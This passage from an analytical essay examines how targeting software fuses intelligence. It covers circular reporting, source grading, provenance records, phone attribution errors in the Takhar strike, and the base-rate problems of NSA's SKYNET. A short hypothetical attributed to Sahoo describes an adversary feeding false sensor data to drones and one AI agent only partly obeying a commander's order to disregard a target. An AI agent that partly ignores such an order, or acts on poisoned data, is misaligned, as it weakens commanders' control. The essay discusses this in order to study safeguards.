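Covariance intersection does better when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, while the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions, because each sensor is more precise where the other is less so. Independent fusion would still give half that variance, 0.8.

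The same idea works for probabilities. Each report on K., taken alone, gives odds of 5 to 9. Averaging the three on a logarithmic scale, with weights that add up to one, gives 5 to 9 again, or 36%. This would protect an approver from false confidence, but the approver would also see 36% when the reports were independent and the right figure was 93%. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates. This need not hold for three or more, so a better cautious method may exist for those cases.

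Graf attributes the lost precision to not knowing the overlap, and so treats it as a reason to measure the overlap. Engineers need records of both sources' errors at the same moments to do this. Accuracy figures for each source alone are not enough because, as Graf shows, two sources can have quite different patterns of error and still be strongly correlated. Engineers can collect such records from sensors that run all day, but usually not for claims about one man's rank, since it may take years to learn whether each report was wrong, if anyone ever does.

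### One informant, a hundred reports

Human reporting has the same problem, which intelligence staff call circular reporting. One account reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like confirmation. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy give the example of a customer who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second customer reads it and posts a poor rating too. The first customer then sees that somebody agrees and posts another. Much of the evidence in the three ratings now comes from one bad meal, even though nobody has lied.

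In the best-known case of intelligence from one source appearing to come from many, the source was an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball. He said he had worked as a chemical engineer in support of an Iraqi biological weapons programme, and his fabricated claims became a significant part of the case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued almost a hundred reports based on it. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories came from Curveball.

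The reports numbered about a hundred, but very few people with direct knowledge were behind them. American officials cited other informants in support, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared one of them a fabricator. Nobody had withdrawn his report, so it stayed in use. A fused score makes that kind of mistake harder to repair, because even after an agency withdraws a report, the score still reflects it until somebody traces every product that used the report and recalculates the score.

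Reviewers can test for circular reporting by asking who originally saw or heard what each report describes, and how the report reached the reviewers. If two reports trace back to the same person or recording, they count as one.

### Grading sources and reports

Intelligence services have long graded reports. The system NATO uses, usually called the Admiralty Code, goes back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. It uses a letter to describe the source and a number to describe the report. The wording below follows the *Admiralty Scale*, a version for use in software.

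| Source | Meaning | Report | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. Grading the source and the report separately is sensible, since a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true.

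A rating of 1 means that other sources confirm the report, but the wording doesn't require those sources to be independent. A circular report can therefore earn the highest grade. Fusion software may then make the error worse by giving the report extra weight because other reports agree with it, and then counting those other reports as well.

F and 6 are also easy to misread. F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability, and 6 means that nobody can judge the information's accuracy, so neither is the worst grade. A programmer who converts the letters into ranks from one to six would place a new informant, about whom the agency knows nothing, below one it knows to be unreliable.

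People also interpret the same grade in quite different ways, as US Army researchers found among officers when they tested the two scales in the 1970s. One person may also interpret a grade differently from one day to the next, so Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people information with varying grades and had them rate some of its qualities more than once. They asked separately about accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness. A doubtful report can still be useful, for instance as a reason to send a drone to look. Fusion software, however, needs a grade to indicate only how far the report should move the odds.

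After fusion, no single grade fits well, because each letter describes one source and the claim that K. is a commander now has several. Staff could keep the best grade, but it would then apply to the weaker sources too. If they kept the worst, adding a weak report that agreed would lower the grade of a well-supported claim. An average makes little sense, because nobody has defined the distance between B and C, and F has no place on the scale.

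Developers can avoid the problem by fixing a likelihood ratio for each grade in advance, but the score then depends heavily on the ratios they choose. Suppose all three reports on K. are B2 and independent. The screen shows 93% if the developers set the ratio for B2 at five, but 75% if they set it at three.

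## Recording and showing the evidence behind a nomination

To judge K.'s 93%, an approver needs a list of what went into it, and the software has to keep that list from the start. Every report gets an identifier when someone creates it, and anything a person or program later makes from the report keeps that identifier. When fusion software merges three reports, it stores all three histories with the score, so a reviewer can compare them to see whether the reports share an origin.

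The chain breaks when someone retypes a report without its identifier or works in a tool that isn't linked to the others. So even a complete history of the Minab database entry would not have led anyone to the analyst's 2019 remark.

### A record for the invented nomination

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, provides a general vocabulary for describing such histories. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a recording or a report. An activity, such as translating a call, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. The standard also defines links between them, such as one entity being derived from another or one agent acting on behalf of another.

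Suppose all three reports on K. go back to one intercepted call. With invented dates, their record might look like this.

| Entity | Comes from | Activity | Agent | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of a call | (original) | Interception | Signals unit | 3 March |
| Report: "K. may be a commander" | Recording | Translation and summary | Analyst A | 4 March |
| Database entry: "commander" | Report | Copying | Clerk B | 6 March |
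| Model output: "likely commander" | Database entry | Scoring | Model, version 4.2 | 9 May |
| Score: 93% | Report, database entry, model output | Fusion | Fusion program, version 2.0 | 10 May |

A reviewer who traces the score back through the second column reaches the same recording three times. The record also shows that the clerk left out the words "may be" when copying the report, and that a score calculated on 10 May is based on a call from early March.

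Because W3C defines an entity as having "some fixed aspects", a place that changes can be recorded as more than one entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston may be a different entity from the same car in Cambridge. A targeting record could likewise treat the Minab building as one entity before the wall went up and another afterward, so that a label for the first would not automatically apply to the second.

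The record also needs to include contrary evidence that did not affect the score. Suppose an informant reported on 2 May that K. is only a driver, and the fusion program gave that report no weight. Someone who traces the score back to its sources won't find the report, because it contributed nothing to the score. The standard can still record it, because it separates what an activity used from what its product came from. It gives the example of an artist who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. The record for K. could likewise list the informant's report as something the program read but gave no weight. If the program never received the report, somebody has to search for it and add it.

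### What the record must hold

For an approver's purposes, a usable record would contain at least the following.

- The sensor or person that made the original observation, and what either could have perceived from that position. For a call, this includes whether the analyst heard the recording or read someone else's transcript.
- The time of the observation, separate from the time of any later edit or calculation.
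- The version of each model and its settings, including the instructions given to a language model. If engineers later find a fault in version 4.2, staff can then find every nomination that depends on it.
- Each human edit, with the old wording, the new wording and the editor's reason.
- Each decision to match two items, such as the decision that the "K." in the call is the "K." in the database.
- Reports that conflict with the claim, whether or not the software used them.

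The claim that K. is a commander and the claim that he is in the house each need their own history.

A tracking system may update an object's position many times a minute, and a record of every update would be too long to read. W3C allows a short form that links a product to its source, and a user can expand it to see the activity in between. A commander might therefore see only the original observations, while an imagery specialist opens the full chain.

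### Taking a source away

A record also lets people test how much a conclusion depends on one piece of evidence by removing it and recalculating the score. If K.'s three reports are independent, removing any one lowers the score from 93% to about 74%. An approver who doubts one analyst can see that the case would be weaker without that analyst, but that the remaining evidence would still favour the claim.

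The reviewer has to remove an origin together with everything that came from it. If the reviewer removes only one report at a time, software that wrongly counts copies as independent reports will make the same error during the test.

| Where the three reports come from | Score after removing one report | Score after removing the call and everything from it |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate observations, one of them the call | 74% | 74% |
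| The call and one separate observation | 74% | 36% |
| The call alone | 74% | 10% |

The middle column is the same in every row, so the simpler test would reassure an approver even when all the evidence came from one call. In the last row, removing the call returns the score to the starting probability of 10%, which means the nomination contains no other evidence about K.'s role.

The same test can reveal a contrary report that the software did count. If the 93% came from four reports in favour and one equally strong report against, removing the one against would raise the score to 99%. The approver should read any report whose removal raises the score.

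### Designs for showing it

With this information, the approver's screen could replace "93%, three sources" with something closer to the following.

| Field | What the approver would see |
|---|---|
| Claim | K. is a militant commander |
| Separate origins | One: a call intercepted on 3 March, reported three times |
| Contrary evidence | Informant, 2 May: K. is a driver (left out of the score) |
| Score without the call | 10% |

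Intelligence analysts have long set out evidence in this way using the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. They list possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then mark which items fit which explanation. For example, K. might be a commander, a driver, or a commander's brother. Weekly calls to a known commander fit all three explanations, so they do little to show which is right. Analysts are also meant to ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong, which is a removal test done by hand. The method's weakness is that the grid includes only the explanations that someone thought of.

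A working group of the International Society of Information Fusion drew up criteria for evaluating how fusion systems handle uncertainty. One is traceability, which means that a system can provide an unbroken history of its inputs and the operations that led to its conclusion. A traceable system can still be inaccurate, so the group treats accuracy separately.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, sketches a display for a submarine's periscope images. When the software cannot determine whether a ship is military or civilian, the display shows the confidence for both and warns the officer. In a test on a photograph of a whaling boat, a classifier rated the boat 28% likely to be a training ship and 20% likely to be a patrol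 boat. A heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that influenced each label, showed that the boat's harpoon had raised the military score. In the paper's scenario, an officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon and concludes that the boat is civilian.

This works because a person can look at the harpoon and correct the software, but a heatmap over a photograph of K. could not establish his rank. The display also logs a click each time the officer acknowledges a warning. The log is useful to a later investigation, but it does not prove that the officer read or understood the warning. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe scenarios and do not report a trial with users.

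*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes provenance tags for military AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. Each conclusion an agent reached would carry a tag naming the sensor feeds, reports and reasoning steps that support it. If staff learned that a source was false, the system would flag and quarantine every conclusion that depended on it, then rebuild those conclusions from other sources. Such tags could have shown American officials which intelligence products still relied on the fabricator whose report nobody withdrew before the Iraq war.

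Sahoo describes a hypothetical mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing and an adversary feeds them false sensor data. Three drones accept the data. The commander orders all eight to disregard the supposed target, but one moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The commander then resets that drone's conclusions, and the tags identify the bad feed so that the other drones stop using it. The numbers in the scenario are illustrative, and Sahoo says the framework's measures still need calibrating. He also notes that an adversary could fake evidence that an honest source was compromised, which would make the system discard correct information.

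### Provenance in software now in use

Some of these functions appear in the public documentation of commercial military software. Palantir's *Create Target* specifies what another program must send to the company's Target Workbench to add a target. It includes a "detection reasoning" field, which can hold the algorithm's name, the model, the model's instructions, a timestamp and a written explanation. The example explanation refers to "unusual heat signatures detected in the area", but the example field doesn't identify the image in which the software found them.

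The whole field is optional. A companion page, Palantir's *Create Target Intel Target*, covers intelligence that users attach to a target. Users must enter the time for which the intelligence is valid and a category, such as intercepted signals, imagery or human reporting, but the source and confidence are optional. The example gives a confidence of 3.0 without a scale. One of the categories is "all source", so a user could attach a fused assessment as a single item alongside some of the reports that went into it. A reader might take them for separate evidence unless the source field showed the overlap.

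Lattice, a system from the American defence company Anduril, has more detailed records of matching. Elastic, a software company whose product connects to Lattice, says it combines radar, cameras, radio signals and transponder data into one shared picture. Every object in that picture must be labelled with the connected system that supplied it, according to Anduril's *Entities overview*. When Lattice treats several tracks as one object, Anduril's *Entity* provides fields for which person or program matched them. If a user decides that two tracks are different objects, Lattice keeps that decision and stops automatic matching from joining them again. The record can include the user's email address, which a reviewer could use to find the person who made a match and ask why.

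Timestamps are harder to interpret. Anduril defines one of Lattice's timestamps as the time the source system last modified the data, and adds that this should generally be the time for which the data is valid. But Lattice discards any change that comes without a new timestamp, so a user who corrects only an object's name must also advance its timestamp, which could make an old observation look recent. Lattice has a separate field for the time of the latest tracking measurement, which would be better to show an approver.

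Most objects in Lattice expire within 30 days, and the system then deletes them, though users can mark some to last indefinitely. Once an object is deleted, an investigator would need a copy kept elsewhere. Elastic's connection to Lattice can collect each creation, update and deletion as it happens.

These documents show what the software can store, but not whether military units fill in the optional fields or whether any of the stored information appears on an approver's screen. It is also unclear whether Maven uses the same fields.

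### What a complete record leaves open

With a perfect record for K., the reviewer could find the call on 3 March and the analyst who translated it. But the record would not be enough to tell whether the speaker was lying or the analyst had mistaken a nickname for a rank. To check for such errors, someone would still have to listen to the recording or find evidence from another source. Curveball's account also had an identifiable origin, but it was false.

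Removal tests also work less well on neural networks than on the simple calculation for K., because a network's score can depend on combinations of sources. Suppose a network gives K. a score of 93% if either his phone calls or a video of him resembles a commander's, and 10% if neither does. If both do, removing just one of them leaves the score at 93%. A reviewer might conclude that neither source matters, even though the score depends entirely on the two of them. Removing sources in groups would reveal this, but ten sources give 1,023 possible combinations to remove.

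Removing a source from a network also has no obvious definition. A model that expects a video has to receive something in its place, and it may treat a blank video as footage of a dark night. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that networks trained on several kinds of data often rely on whichever is easiest to learn from. Some models that answer questions about images largely ignore the image. A model's overall accuracy does not reveal this, and methods that assign each kind of data a share of the credit can make it look as though a network used several kinds when it mostly used one.

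Developers can avoid part of the problem by having a separate model assess each source and then combining the results with a simple formula. A breakdown of the score by source then shows how the system calculated it, although the system may lose accuracy if the important clues lie in combinations of sources. A network that processes all the sources together can also produce a separate answer for each source on request, but those answers may not explain its combined score.

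### Do people catch more errors when they see the evidence?

In the best test of a breakdown by source, Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also received a written explanation. The AI was right 75% of the time, both when the two assessments agreed and when they conflicted, so people could not use agreement to tell whether the advice was correct.

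Participants who saw the two assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Those who saw them disagree behaved as if they hadn't seen the disagreement, although Mishra and colleagues had expected the breakdown to help most in those cases. Written explanations did make decisions more accurate, but this doesn't show that they helped people catch the AI's errors. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people can become more accurate simply by following it more often.

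The experiment resembles the case where K.'s three reports agree because they are copies. A screen that lists the reports separately, without showing where each came from, could make the approver more confident for no good reason.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. They built a chatbot that analyses how visitors use a website and links each figure it reports to the steps that produced it. If the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchases, a reader can point at the number and see that it is the difference between the 67.3% who put something in a cart and the 36% who reached the checkout.

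Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, comparing these citations with computer code and with no explanation. When every claim was correct, people with citations rated the claims as more accurate than people with no explanation did. When some claims contained deliberate errors, people with citations rated the false ones as less accurate than either of the other groups did. An approver's display should produce the same pattern. But the participants were rating claims, not making decisions, and they had the evidence needed to spot an error in front of them. In K.'s case, the original translation might be wrong even if every step is correct.

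Opening the sources seems to help too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with help from ChatGPT. On 11 occasions they answered correctly when ChatGPT was wrong, and on seven of those they had checked its sources. People checked sources on 30 occasions, and on four of those they still agreed with a wrong answer. The numbers are small, and participants chose when to check, so more careful people may have done more of the checking. The presence of sources generally made people more confident, unless they noticed a problem with the sources.

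A fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong suggestion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. With text explanations, people with no AI experience switched to wrong suggestions in 73.3% of cases, compared with 36.9% for people with some. Experienced users switched to wrong suggestions most often with bar charts, in 59.0% of cases. Training may therefore help with one format but not another.

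People also skip explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which about 200 participants said they used the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong, which is when they most needed them. The explanations did not measurably change how often people followed wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which probably reports the same experiment, describes this as somewhat reassuring because earlier studies had found that fluent summaries led people to wrong conclusions. The paper suggests that explanations tied to specific evidence may make flaws easier to notice, but warns that selectively chosen evidence could be very persuasive.

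None of these participants was approving a strike. A trained approver may know the subject better than a participant judging car prices, but may also have less time and face pressure to agree. The reported alerts before the Minab strike also suggest that people can see a warning and not act on it.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating how it affects the reliability of the advice. For K., the informant's report would appear at the top of the screen, with a note that the software had left it out. The approver also needs to know that the three agreeing reports came from one call, so the screen shouldn't hide everything else.

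## Checking that a phone belongs to the person targeted

All the evidence that K. is a commander goes back to one phone call on 3 March. The interception established only that a certain SIM card was in use, and somebody then concluded that the speaker was K. If the software also used that phone to place him in the house, the claims about his role and his location both depend on who was carrying it.

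Reviewers can check device attribution more easily if they break the surrounding argument into separate claims. The number analysts are following must belong to the device they think it does, the device must be in the house, K. must be carrying it now, and he must be a militant commander. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the earlier claims are true.

| Link | Probability | Whole chain so far |
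|---|---|---|
| The identifier belongs to this device | 95% | 95% |
| The device is in this house | 85% | 81% |
| K. is carrying it now | 85% | 69% |
| K. is a militant commander | 90% | 62% |

Each of the four figures is at least 85%, but the whole chain holds only about 62% of the time. For it to hold 93% of the time, the links would have to average more than 98% each. The chance that K. is in the house is somewhat higher than the table suggests, because he may be at home without his phone. But if he has lent the phone to his brother, a strike aimed at the phone would kill the brother.

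Strengthening one link has a limited effect on the total. Raising the third figure from 85% to 99% brings the total to only 72%. Suppose instead that someone who knows K. recognises him at the house on live video, and that such recognitions are right 95% of the time. The phone is then no longer needed to locate him, and the total rises to about 86%. This works only if the evidence of his role does not come from the phone. In K.'s case it all comes from the call, and seeing him in the house would not show that he was the man who spoke.

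### What phone metadata records

Metadata is what a network records about a call apart from the words. It typically includes the numbers involved, the time and length of the call, and the cell (the area one antenna serves). A SIM card has its own identity code, the operator assigns a phone number to it, and the handset has a separate serial number. If someone moves the SIM to another handset, the network records a different serial number and analysts can notice the swap, but all three identifiers stay the same if the owner hands the whole phone to a cousin. Registration records may attach a name to the number, but it can be the SIM buyer's name rather than the user's.

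Location estimates vary widely in precision. A cell may cover a few hundred metres in a city and tens of kilometres in open country. A network can narrow the phone's location by measuring how long the signal takes to arrive, though in GSM, an older mobile standard, the measurement comes in steps of about 550 metres. Aircraft that pick up the signal from several positions can locate the phone much more precisely. Satellite positioning in the phone is usually accurate to a few metres under open sky, but less accurate indoors.

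What matters to an approver is how many homes lie within the margin of error. A circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 7,900 square metres, which means about 40 houses in a crowded district with one house per 200 square metres. With a radius of 10 metres, it means one or two. The approver also needs to know how often the phone really is inside the circle, since engineers may draw it to contain the phone 95% of the time or only two times in three. A pin on a map leaves out both figures. It may also be out of date, because an idle phone can go an hour or more without contacting the network. (Militaries also use phone data to estimate whether civilians have left an area, which the next section covers.)

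### The Takhar strike

On 2 September 2010, US forces attacked an election convoy from the air in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. They said they had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. The most prominent of the dead was Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning for his nephew, a parliamentary candidate. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, investigated for months, and its analyst interviewed survivors, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible. Clark (2011) concluded in *The Takhar attack* that the unit had mistaken two different men for the same person.

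*Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, a post on the American national-security blog emptywheel, quotes the passages of her full report that explain how analysts linked the phone to Amin. Information from a detainee in US custody led them to Amin, the detainee's relative. They mapped a group of insurgents by monitoring mobile phones and saw that Amin had been calling a number in Kabul. They came to believe that someone had passed that number's SIM card on to Amin, who was now using it and calling himself Zabet Amanullah. The simpler explanation was that the phone belonged to another man, whose name was Zabet Amanullah.

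If Clark's account in *The Takhar Case* (2014) is right, most of the chain was sound. Amin was the shadow deputy governor, the analysts were following the SIM card they meant to follow, and it was in the convoy. The error was in the third link, because Amin wasn't carrying the phone. In Clark's account, this error also led the unit to assume that the people travelling with Amanullah were his fighters.

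General David Petraeus, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, rejected this account, saying "We knew" in the television documentary *Kill/Capture* (Grey and Edge, 2011). He cited days of continuous surveillance and other intelligence that confirmed it. American officials said Amanullah had led a double life and that his real name was Amin. One said insurgents had remarked after the strike that the Americans had killed their target. A military review called the attack "selective, surgical and legitimate", though it could not rule out civilian casualties.

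Days of video can show where a man with a phone goes and whom he meets, but not his name or his history. The insurgents' remark would be stronger evidence if they made it before news reports named Amin, but the official didn't say when that was.

Amin turned out to be alive, contrary to the military's account. Michael Semple, a former UN official who had worked in the region for 20 years, met him in March 2011. In an article quoted in Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing*, Semple explains that the man carried an identity card and described family relationships that also appeared in the special forces' notes. According to the network's reply to the military, which Foust (2011) reproduces in *Pretty Unreal*, Clark had also compared Amin's biography with accounts from two other independent sources. An impostor would have needed to know a great deal about Amin. Outsiders can't properly examine the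 military's side because the signals intelligence is still secret, but the public evidence strongly favours Clark.

The unit had several chances to find the mistake. Amin said that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the strike. If the analysts had a record of that call, they had evidence of two people on two phones, though it is unclear whether they were monitoring the phone Amin was using by then. Checking Amanullah's background would also have helped. He was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001, was well known in the province and at the presidential palace, and had been covered by local media during the campaign. But officers in the unit told Clark that they were not tracking a name and were "targeting the telephones". The name Amanullah gave on the phone was an excellent clue, but the analysts had dismissed it as an alias.

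In a later article, *Afghanistan*, Clark traces the confusion to the analysis of who called whom. A chart of calls places a man close to a Taliban official if they talk often, whether he is a subordinate, a relative or an old acquaintance.

The military said that fewer than 1% of its kill-or-capture operations harmed civilians, but that figure could not have revealed the error because the military counted Amanullah as the man it had meant to kill. In November 2013, a London judge dismissed a relative's claim without having to decide who Amanullah was, because there was too little evidence that a British police agency had helped compile the target list.

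### Inferring a role from behaviour

In Takhar the analysts started with a named man. Software can also search for people nobody has named yet by looking for a behavioural signature, a pattern of phone use or travel that known militants share. NSA's *SKYNET*, a leaked presentation on behaviour analytics, lists several such patterns, including mostly incoming calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, phones that are often off, repeated visits to places of interest, and people travelling together.

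These phone habits all have ordinary explanations. People with little money may take calls but rarely make them, because the caller pays. Others swap SIM cards to get cheaper rates, or switch their phones off to save the battery where the electricity supply is poor. A signature is useful only if it is much more common among militants than among everyone else. Even then, the chance that a person who matches it is a real target depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets in the population.

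Suppose 1,000 of a million phone users are true targets. Software that detects 90% of them produces 900 correct flags. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, it adds 999 incorrect ones. A flag is then right about 47% of the time, but an approver might take the 0.1% false-alarm rate to mean that a flag is 99.9% certain.

| True targets in a million | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance a flag is right |
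|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

Detecting more of the targets hardly increases the share of flags that are correct. If the software in the first row found all 1,000, its flags would still be correct only half the time.

A flag can still be a very good lead. In the first row, it raises the probability that someone is a target from 0.1% to 47%. One independent report with a likelihood ratio of five, as used earlier for the reports on K., would then raise it to 82%. A report based on the same phone records wouldn't count as independent.

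### The SKYNET slides

The US National Security Agency tried such a search on most of Pakistan's phones. A second presentation, the agency's *SKYNET*, describes an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The agency looked for strangers who used their phones as known couriers did, and it deliberately ignored whether they had ever called a known courier.

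The agency had only seven known courier identifiers, each a phone number paired with a SIM code. It set one pair aside, trained a model on the rest, tested whether the model could find the missing pair, and repeated this for the others. For comparison, it used 100,000 randomly chosen identifiers and assumed none belonged to a courier.

| Method | False alarms when the model misses half the couriers |
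|---|---|
| Similarity to the average known courier | 20% |
| Random forest | 0.18% |
| Random forest with extra training data | 0.008% |

A random forest combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The extra training data came from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". Analysts kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so the model may have partly learned what the analysts already found suspicious.

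The last figure rests on very little data. Half of seven pairs is three or four, and 0.008% of 100,000 is eight identifiers. Applied to 55 million, the 0.008% rate gives 4,400 wrong flags, while 0.18% gives 99,000. The agency didn't estimate how many real couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the best model would have found 500 of them, and about one flag in ten would have been right.

The agency also looked at the 100 identifiers that the model ranked highest, where false alarms should be rarer. Six were already under surveillance, 46 times as many as a random selection would contain. NSA called this "hopefully indicative" of good performance in practice, but described its findings as preliminary. The agency monitors people for many reasons, so existing surveillance does not confirm that the model was right about those six, and there is no such evidence for the other 94. It is also unclear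 whether any of the six came from the reports used in training, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

One person in the slides was Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), a slide from June 2012 shows his photograph, name and watch-list number, labels him a member of al-Qaeda, and lists his employer. A university archive's description of NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) links the label to his travel to Peshawar and Lahore.

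Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, so his work could easily involve the same travel and contacts as a courier's. The agency apparently had the right phone and the right man but drew the wrong conclusion about his role. The label may not have come from the model, since he already had a watch-list number. The same slide also listed his job, which was the innocent explanation for his travel and contacts.

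There is a separate dispute over whether the programme contributed to strikes. Benton's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a 2016 commentary that connected the slides with a remark by a former director of the CIA and the NSA, "we kill people based on metadata". According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because a flaw in how it trained the model made the results unsound. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) made the more cautious claim that thousands of Pakistanis may have been mislabelled.

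The arithmetic makes large-scale mislabelling plausible. The claim about deaths also needs evidence that someone turned a flag into a nomination, and the courier slides contain none. An intelligence agency may prefer to follow a courier to his leaders, and Zaidan was still alive in 2015, when he spoke to The Intercept. There is better evidence for the use of phone data to locate targets than to choose them. In 2014 the Afghanistan Analysts Network drew attention to a report that the NSA's electronic surveillance was the main method of locating targets for drone strikes. Officials can choose a target on other grounds and still follow the wrong person's phone when they try to find him.

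### The leaked drone study

In 2015 The Intercept published parts of a secret Pentagon study of American strikes in Yemen and Somalia between January 2011 and the summer of 2012. According to The Intercept's *Firing Blind*, intercepted signals made up more than half of the intelligence on targets, although the study called them an inferior form of intelligence. Each month the military received only 160 reports based on mobile-phone data in Somalia and 50 in Yemen, compared with about 8,900 in Afghanistan.

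Analysts used video as a second check. After locating a phone, they looked for distinguishing physical features in the person near it. A British document on targeted killing in Afghanistan describes watching someone leave a fixed location and checking whether the phone's signal moved in a similar way. This is a good test of whether the person being watched is carrying the phone, because few other people are likely to take the same route at the same time. It can't establish who that person is, and the man in the Takhar video would probably have passed it.

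The test also needs an aircraft overhead, and there were too few. Most targets in Yemen were about 500 kilometres from the main American base in Djibouti, and some in Somalia were over 1,000 kilometres away, so aircraft could spend half their flying time travelling there and back. When commanders gathered several aircraft over one target before a strike, they stopped watching other targets. Only some of the Reaper drones had high-definition video.

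After a strike, drones collected evidence of whether the target's phone had been destroyed. Such evidence can confirm that the missile hit the phone, but not who was carrying it. Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, made the same point about evidence gathered before a strike, telling The Intercept that "what you really intercepted was the phone". He wanted human sources to confirm that the person was there.

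Human sources can also be wrong. US officials said in 2011 that they had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials hadn't told them he was at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played", one said, though the Yemeni government disputed the report. The officers in the Takhar case also told Clark they had learned to be wary of tip-offs. An approver therefore needs a second source that had no stake in the answer and could have contradicted the first.

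The study is limited as evidence because the military wanted more bases, drones and eavesdropping equipment, and so had an interest in describing the gaps fully. The study also treated the gaps mainly as a problem of efficiency and reported little on how often strikes killed the wrong person. Jurecic (2015), in *What The Intercept Found in “The Drone Papers”*, lists the contents of the wider leak as two slide presentations on Somalia and Yemen, one on a campaign in Afghanistan, and a "geolocation watchlist". The watchlist appeared on the terminals of people conducting drone operations and linked the codes of SIM cards and handsets to named individuals. An analyst's guess about who uses a phone looks like a fact when it is displayed this way.

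Attribution errors are easier to find when troops capture people. Grey and Edge filmed American soldiers in Khost who raided the wrong compound, detained a tribal elder and released him without charge a few hours later. In Yemen and Somalia, 75% of operations were strikes, and afterwards usually nobody was on the ground to search the house or question anyone.

These documents are more than a decade old, and newer software may attribute phones more accurately. Outsiders have little evidence to judge whether it does. Even for Israel's Lavender system, they rely mostly on interviews rather than test results like the NSA's.

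### What a second source could confirm

An approver can't personally carry out the checks in this table, but can ask whether a reviewer has done so.

| Link | A useful second source | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier belongs to this device | Network records of which SIM was in which handset, and when | Little, if the records are recent |
| The device is in this house | A location estimate made by a different method | Often, which of several neighbouring homes |
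| K. is carrying it now | Video of a man moving with the phone, and recognition by someone who knows K. | Whether he has handed it to someone since |
| K. is a militant commander | Captured papers, or a witness with direct knowledge | Usually the role itself, which remains a judgement |

Technical records can largely settle the first two links. The third requires a person or a recording that connects K. himself to the phone, and any answer goes out of date quickly. A reviewer could compare the voice on the call with a recording known to be K.'s, but a match would apply only to 3 March.

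K.'s role is hardest to confirm from outside, because the people who know it best are his associates and they have reasons to lie. More phone data won't help much if the first call was misattributed. There is already another source, the informant who reported that K. is a driver. A commander might well borrow his driver's phone, so the intercepted call and the informant's report could both be accurate even if K. is the wrong man. A reviewer could test this by asking the informant who else uses the phone.

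## Checking for civilians the sensors did not detect

Even if reviewers have confirmed that K. is a commander and is in the house, the approver still has to judge the last line on the screen, "No civilians observed". For the other lines, a reviewer can ask to see a recording or a report, but the software has no entry for anyone the sensors did not detect.

The same three words could appear in any of these situations.

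| What happened at the house | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Nobody was there | Long observation by sensors that would have shown people |
| Nobody looked | A log of which sensors watched, and when |
| A family was under a roof that the camera can't see through | A different kind of sensor, or someone who knows the household |
| A child crossed the courtyard in full view, and the software or analyst missed her | A second look at the same video |
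| An analyst saw a teenager and labelled him a fighter | A second opinion on the label |

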